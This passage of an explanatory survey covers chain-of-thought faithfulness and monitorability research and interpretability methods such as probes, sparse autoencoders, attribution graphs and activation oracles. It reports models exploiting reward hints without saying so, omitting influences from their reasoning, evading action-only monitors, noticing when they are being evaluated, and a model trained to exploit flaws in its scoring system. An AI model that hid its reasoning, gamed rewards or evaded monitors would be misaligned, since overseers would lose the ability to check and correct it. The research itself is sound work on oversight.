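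These were not reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, tested whether newer reasoning models do better, using six kinds of hint. In Young's account of the results, when a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, did so 39 percent of the time. More reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. In experiments where training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

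Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, far above the 2025 figures. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. For example, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion weights, but they scored 81.0 and 56.3 percent.

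DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, and its rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39 to 74.8 percent. Young suggests three reasons: the newer hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. None of these is a change in how well a given model reports its reasons, so the higher rate does not show that reasoning became more faithful between the two studies.

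The choice of judge matters even when the runs are identical. Young also classified every case with a second procedure, which searched the reasoning for keywords such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two procedures gave quite different results for some hints:

| What the hint says | Cases | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
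|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

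Young reads the Claude Sonnet 4 column as showing that models usually acknowledge rule-breaking but tend not to acknowledge social pressure. That pattern disappears under the keyword search, where the professor hint has the highest rate of all. This is probably because the keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argues for C on other grounds would pass the keyword search but could fail Claude Sonnet 4's check.

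The judging procedure also changes how models rank for honest reasoning, even on the same transcripts. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge and first under the other procedure, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from third to ninth. Another problem is that the panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, while a typical chain from the smaller OLMo model had 3,818 tokens, which is probably about four times as long.

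Some answers also change by chance. A model with no strong preference between two options might switch after any change to the prompt, and the test would wrongly attribute the switch to the hint. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that noise can dominate individual cases in tests of this type, and released a method for filtering out such cases. The problem is greatest for weak hints, because they change few answers and chance switches can make up a larger share of the total. With the claim about an earlier conversation, the answer changed in 650 of about 6,000 runs. Suppose that in 3 percent of the runs the model had moved to the target by chance and had no reason to mention the hint. Those runs would make up about 180 of the 650 cases, and the model would have mentioned the hint in about 49 percent of the remaining cases, instead of 35.5 percent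 of all 650.

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then a separate response to the user, and they seem to acknowledge a hint far more often in the chain than in the response. In a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the chains but only 28.6 percent of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, since a response is much shorter than the reasoning and omits most of it anyway. A user who sees only the response would still usually not learn that the hint had mattered, although models differ widely, and Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in 79.9 percent of its responses.

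### What an unmentioned hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into these results. A network's computation is spread over many components, so a chain of thought, which is short and linear, has to leave things out. On this view, a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models answered questions from three datasets, with hints from a professor, from attached data, or from black squares that marked the correct option in the worked examples and the hinted option in the question. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed the hint test, and nearly all of them failed with the attached data and the black squares. Many of the same chains, more than half for some models,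 passed other tests of whether the answer changes when the reasoning or the model's knowledge of it is damaged.

Next, they tried to separate incomplete accounts from unfaithful ones. If the model is leaving the hint out only because it has to be selective, they reasoned, then repeated attempts should eventually produce a chain that mentions it. They generated 128 chains per question. If $n$ of them switched to the target and $c$ of those mentioned the hint, the probability that a random set of $k$ contains at least one mention is

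$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the questions. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the other two kinds of hint, the figure hardly rose.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The measure can never fall as $k$ grows, and it rises quickly even when mentions are rare. If a model mentioned the hint in 13 percent of its chains on every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava reply to the charge of cherry-picking that random mentions would not produce such different curves for different hints. But random mentions could produce different curves if the mention rate varied between hints, since a rate close to zero gives a nearly flat curve. The experiment also doesn't establish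 that chains omit hints for lack of space, because it gave the models more attempts, not more room in each one. Chen and colleagues had found that unfaithful chains tended to be longer than faithful ones, which doesn't fit well with that explanation either. And most people read only one chain, so the rate for a single attempt is the one that matters to them.

The reply's best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the hint into a part that goes through the written reasoning and a part that bypasses it. Let $c$ be the chain that the model wrote without the hint, $c_h$ the chain it wrote with the hint, $x_h$ the question with the hint added, and $P$ the probability of the target answer. Then

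$$\text{direct effect} = P(x_h, c) - P(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P(x, c_h) - P(x, c),$$

again averaged over questions. For the direct effect, the researchers show the model the hint but paste in the reasoning it wrote without it. For the indirect effect, they remove the hint and paste in the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. If the chain were a pure afterthought, the indirect effect would be zero.

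For the professor hint, the indirect effect was nonzero in all nine combinations of small model and dataset, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. The two effects were often similar in size. The direct effect was generally larger when attached data gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was larger for the black squares. Tests on two larger models gave broadly similar results, except that the indirect effect was negative for Qwen-3-32B with the attached data. There, the written reasoning on average pushed the model away from the answer that the hint favoured, so it can hardly explain why the model chose that answer.

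So a chain of thought that omits the hint can still affect the answer, and the hint test alone doesn't show that it is decorative. But reasoning can affect an answer without explaining it. Suppose a model that screens job applications sees an applicant's age. The age leads it to write about gaps in the applicant's experience, and those sentences then lead it to reject the application. Mediation analysis would show that the reasoning strongly affected the decision. The reasoning would still mislead a reader who took it at face value, because the model would have written something different about a younger applicant with the same record.

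The compression argument has the same weakness. Every explanation leaves something out, but the hint is the one factor that the experimenter knows changed the answer. If an account of why the model chose C omits the reason it switched from A, it leaves out what the reader wanted to know. Zaman and Srivastava seem to accept part of this, because they describe the hint test as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. They object to calling that measure faithfulness, and they say they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

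They also report another weakness in their numbers. The language model that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint agreed with human annotators 80 percent of the time, but it found only 31 percent of the real mentions, and only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real. (Agreement can still be high because most chains don't mention the hint.) The comparison with other tests held up when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words. The figures for repeated attempts are harder to defend, because each additional attempt is another chance for a false detection.

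A hint test shows that a reader cannot treat a model's failure to mention a factor as evidence that the factor played no part in its answer. The reply doesn't refute that conclusion, which is the most important one for someone who wants to know whether a decision depended on age or on a user's stated opinion. The test doesn't show that what the model wrote is false.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

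The case for trusting a chain of thought is strongest when the model cannot do the task without one. The range of such tasks shrank considerably during 2026.

Much of the evidence comes from work on monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines this as how far an observer can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether its developers intended that. A monitor needs only some sign of trouble anywhere in the chain of thought, whereas an explanation has to give the actual grounds for an answer. A model whose chain of thought reveals too little to monitor is therefore unlikely to explain its answers well.

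*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described reading models' chains of thought as a promising but imperfect way to monitor them, warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The first measurements were fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling the content of their chains of thought when told to do so, and that further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. This is encouraging because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on demand probably cannot deliberately leave things out either.

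By the end of the year, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), added that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, but it doesn't need that text to get the answer, so a reader has less reason to assume that the answer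 came from the text.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it unprompted. It also found that some recent models more often escaped notice when a monitor could see only their actions.

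OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study by Wang and colleagues, tracks two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what the chain contains. Models can do more without written reasoning when their initial training gives them lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text better. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make the chain easier for a model to control, a less reassuring result than the one from March. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but together they take them to mean that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

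The link with perplexity is the more worrying of the two, because developers are trying to improve prediction. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link and asks all frontier laboratories to publish how perplexity and monitorability move together. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers several times. That would let the network compute more before writing each token, so it would have less need to write out intermediate results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that outside researchers had raised similar concerns about Astra in September. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI acknowledged a significant decline in how well its model's reasoning can be monitored, and Google DeepMind said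 that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions.

Tests of written reasoning may become less informative. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model reasons differently when it takes a question for a test, it may acknowledge planted hints at a different rate in ordinary use.

AISI still considers monitoring chains of thought useful, especially for behaviour that is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. Developers might reverse some of them deliberately. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become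 less informative, and in other models it helped monitors to predict unsafe responses. This training is less promising as a way to produce faithful explanations, because a chain written to justify an answer the model had already settled on would also carry a great deal of information about that answer.

A stricter remedy guarantees that the answer depends on the text the model writes. In Faithful CoT, a method Young describes, the model translates a question into a computer program or a set of logical rules, which separate software runs to get the answer. The reader then knows that the program produced the answer, but not why the model translated the question that way. Many questions also cannot be translated into a program or rules.

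Outsiders have few ways to follow these changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give third parties access to chains of thought and publish four indicators. Two cover the quality of the reasoning text, including its faithfulness, and two cover how well monitoring works. The paper found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed the full set.

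## What can be learned from the network's internal activity?

Models increasingly solve problems without writing out the steps, but anyone with white-box access can still record their activations as they compute the answer. Interpreting those activations is harder. Some methods can show only that a piece of information is present. Others support claims about how the network reached its answer, but those claims depend on more assumptions.

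### Probes and patching

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations at the word "Dallas" contain the fact that Dallas is in Texas. They could record the activations for a few hundred American cities, label each city "Texas" or "not Texas", and fit a simple classifier called a linear probe:

$$p(\text{Texas}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}h + b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one position in one layer, and fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the probe then works on cities outside its training data, the activations contain information about the state, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to predict locations and dates from a language model's activations (cited in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

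A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. For example, a probe could probably also detect from the activations at "Dallas" that the word starts with D, which is irrelevant to answering "Austin". A probe can also miss information that is there. If the network marked Texas by making exactly one of two numbers high, no weighted sum of those two numbers could detect it.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses what is there. For the Dallas prompt, it could work like this:

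1. Run the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt, but replace the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".

With $z$ for the score of each possible next token, the effect is

$$\bigl(z_{\text{Sacramento}} - z_{\text{Austin}}\bigr)_{\text{patched}} - \bigl(z_{\text{Sacramento}} - z_{\text{Austin}}\bigr)_{\text{original}}.$$

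A large effect means that something at that location causally affects the answer. It doesn't show what that something is, since the two prompts differ in the city as well as the state. The result also depends on the comparison prompt. Activations from a prompt about Houston would still lead to "Austin", so the same location would look unimportant.

If replacing a component's activations has little effect on the output, that is weak evidence that the component does nothing, because another part of the network may produce the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel pathways for almost every prompt they investigated. A large effect can also mislead if the inserted activations push the network into a state that it would not normally reach.

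### Sparse autoencoders

Probing and patching work best when a researcher already has a hypothesis, and Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with one will often be the hardest step. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce candidates without one. An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns the activations $x$ into a list of feature values $f$, most of which are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one direction for each active feature:

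$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones as well. Researchers train the SAE on activations from a large body of text to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once. In the simplest version, $S(f)$ is the sum of the feature values. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

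The objective used to train an SAE does not refer to meaning. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives the feature a label such as "Texas". A researcher can therefore conclude from an SAE only that a pattern recurs in the activations and helps to reconstruct them. Finding out whether the network uses the pattern requires an intervention.

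Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the network's true basic units, but Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries were not simply more complete versions of smaller ones. They tested this mainly on GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, with eight SAEs whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. As the dictionary grew, the average squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44.

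Leask and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of 1,536 features with one of 768 and found that 657 features in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger one, so the smaller SAE was missing information.

Other features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones, which the sparsity penalty encourages. For example, a network might represent colours and shapes separately. A small SAE might describe a blue square with two features, "blue" and "square", each with a value of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A larger SAE has room for a "blue square" feature that points halfway between those two directions. If the two original directions are at right angles and every direction has length 1,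 this feature gives exactly the same reconstruction with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty falls to $\sqrt{2}\lambda$. The combined feature therefore gives a lower loss, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions that the first had learned. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. From these breakdowns, a language model could pick the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The breakdowns were incomplete, because the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions.

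Whether a model "has a feature for Einstein" depends partly on the dictionary size someone chose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. That makes sense for a researcher with a specific goal, but two competent evaluators could then describe the same activations with different lists of concepts.

### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

A list of features doesn't explain how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to connect features in an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind a single output token.

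They first train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the network's MLPs do instead of rebuilding the activations it reads. In their version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If $x_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and $a_\ell$ for the feature values there, the imitation of the MLP's output is

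$$a_\ell = \sigma(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a_k.$$

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model that is easier to read but makes mistakes. For each prompt, the researchers add terms called error nodes to correct these mistakes. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the real model computed. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the real one, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

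With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is the product $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the value of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences on it. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so software removes the weaker ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

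In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming groups both promote "Austin", directly and through a group of features specific to that word. "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's main steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the results. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their original values, which is stronger than switching them off.

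| Step in the graph | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" activates Texas | Inhibit the "Dallas" features | Texas features weaken, capital-naming features barely change, and the model names other state capitals |
| "Capital" activates capital-naming | Inhibit the "capital" features | Capital-naming features weaken and Texas features barely change |
| Capital-naming promotes "Austin" | Inhibit the capital-naming features | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
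| Texas promotes "Austin" | Replace Texas features with California features from the Oakland prompt | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most informative because the model changed its answer even though the direct connection from "Dallas" still favoured "Austin". This shows that the route through the state can determine the output. The first test can't separate the two routes, because inhibiting "Dallas" weakens both. None of the tests explains how attention moved the information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, since the graph takes the attention patterns as given.

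Changes in the output are also better evidence than changes in other features, because the researchers hold part of the network fixed during an intervention, which guarantees that some effects on features will agree with the graph. Even so, the graphs have much stronger support than most explanations of a language model. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for studying the insides of networks, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

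### What attribution graphs leave out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. They call their published examples a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token, and its normalised error was 21.7 percent. For a small 18-layer model, the best figure was 11.5 percent. Without the correction terms, the small model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. (The set left out tokens that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

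The error is larger on some prompts than on others. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malware, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node. The graph showed features related to refusal, but not what had activated them. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on unusual prompts like this one, which are also the kind that someone checking a model for safety would want to understand.

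Fixing the attention patterns causes a different kind of failure. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model sometimes gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features that recognise famous names suppress them.

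Labels are another source of error. Addition is an unusually easy case, because researchers can check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it detected only the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer concepts such as refusal. Features can be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

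All this takes a lot of human time. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. Each graph covers only one token, so explaining every token of a 300-token answer at that rate would take 300 to 600 hours. Many of those tokens would be of no interest, but someone would have to decide which to skip.

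### Models that describe activations in words

One way to save labour is to have a language model read the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" about another model's activations. The prompt to the oracle contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the researchers add an activation $v_i$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activation $h_i$, scaled to the same length:

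$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions a model was following, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

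A correct answer doesn't show that the oracle found it in the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and then answers as any reader of that text could. If we ask whether the model considers a user upset, the oracle might reconstruct a message full of complaints and infer from it that the user is upset, whether or not the model had inferred this.

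Karvonen and colleagues partly avoided this by asking for information that was not in the text. In one test, they used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Their oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. Oracles can therefore recover some information that is not in the text, but in this test most of the answers were still wrong.

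*Natural language autoencoders* don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied them to three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which is much more capable than the model in the Dallas example. One language model writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both to minimise $\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$, and report the fraction of variance explained:

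$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even to make sense, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To guard against this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries. When they later paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

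More seriously, the descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction score improved, so a better score doesn't mean a more truthful description. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, not for claims about what the model was thinking, which people most want to know about.

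The researchers therefore use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were active before the tool responded. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the early calculation.

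Researchers can also test these descriptions by intervening on the activations. Before writing the second line of a couplet, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to be planning to rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of its activations, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting the rest to match. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The failures could mean that the description was wrong, but they could also come from poor reconstruction or from intervening at the wrong layer.

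### Many circuits, one network

All these methods are incomplete, and even a perfect reconstruction might still allow more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would pick out a single explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. They call this identifiability, a term from statistics for whether data can uniquely determine a model's parameters.

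Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. A network can compute XOR from simpler operations in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds. These different algorithms give identical outputs, and an explanation of the network should include which one it uses.

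The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible subset of the network on its own. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning subsets that gave the right output every time. For each one, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logical operations that matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. The two match perfectly if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched, in a total of 159 different ways. These causal tests therefore did not show which algorithm the network was using.

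As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in the experiment had exactly one explanation, and preferring the simplest did not narrow the choice to one.

These counts probably exaggerate the practical problem. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm, a difference that would matter little to someone who wants to know the algorithm. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline levelled off after four operations.

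A language model has to do many things with the same weights, which might further narrow the set of valid circuits. But it is also much larger, and nobody can list all its circuits to check. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that transformers may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

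### Predicting interventions without a unique explanation

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also recount a dispute about whether some interventions work by activating "dormant pathways" that the network doesn't normally use. If they do, the resulting explanation would misdescribe the mechanism. The researchers whose method was criticised replied, in part, that their explanations still predicted the model's behaviour and let them control it.

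The Dallas graph supports this reply. It omits the attention patterns and much else, and other graphs might fit equally well. But it correctly predicted the effect of the California swap, which is enough for someone who only wants to change the answer.

So far, such predictions are accurate only over short distances in the network. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of the same changes in the replacement model and the real one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the discrepancies grew quickly in later layers. The predictions can also be right for one intervention and wrong for a very similar one. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in $36 + 59$, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given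 92, because $6 + 6 = 12$, but the model answered 91.

Two explanations that predict the same results for every intervention tried so far may predict different results for the next one. This matters little to a researcher who can run the next test, but an auditor may need to know how a model will behave in situations that nobody can test in advance.

The reply also works much better for claims that something is present than for claims that nothing else is. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar miss in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the network referred to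 this hidden motive, but those of a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the specific flaws and not the motive.

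## Why do faithfulness metrics reach opposite verdicts on the same explanation?

An evaluator can test many explanations without looking inside the model, by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. A faithfulness metric turns the result into a score. Most of these metrics apply to feature attributions, which score the words of the input, and to rationales, which select some of the words without scoring them. An attribution becomes a rationale if we keep only its top-ranked words. Two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders even when every measurement is exact.

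### Three metrics and a short review

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two widely used metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on the input $x$. For a rationale $R$, let $x^{R}$ be the input with only the words in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input without them. Then

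$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A lower sufficiency score is better because it means the rationale alone preserves most of the prediction. For comprehensiveness, a higher score is better because it means removing the rationale weakens the prediction.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies to an attribution $\phi$:

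$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $\phi^{\top} I$ is the attribution's prediction of how far the score will fall, and $s(x) - s(x - I)$ is how far it actually falls. Lower values of the metric are better. If each change deletes a single word, $\phi^{\top} I$ is that word's attribution.

Suppose a model reads the review "Excellent, never boring" and gives these scores for "positive":

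| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| "Excellent, never boring" | 0.95 |
| "excellent" | 0.90 |
| "never" | 0.50 |
| "never boring" | 0.85 |
| "Excellent, boring" | 0.55 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the rationales "excellent" and "never" in opposite orders. "Excellent" has a sufficiency score of $0.95 - 0.90 = 0.05$, far better than the 0.45 for "never" (lower is better). But deleting "never" lowers the model's score by 0.40, while deleting "excellent" lowers it by only 0.10, so "never" is the more faithful rationale by comprehensiveness.

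Both results are correct. "Excellent" is enough for the model to classify the review as positive, but the model doesn't need it because "never boring" is also praise. "Never" means little by itself, but without it "boring" counts against the film.

Infidelity can disagree with both. Take three possible attributions, and suppose that $I$ deletes either "excellent" or "never" with equal probability:

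| Attribution | "excellent" | "never" | Sufficiency of top word (low is better) | Comprehensiveness of top word (high is better) | Infidelity (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

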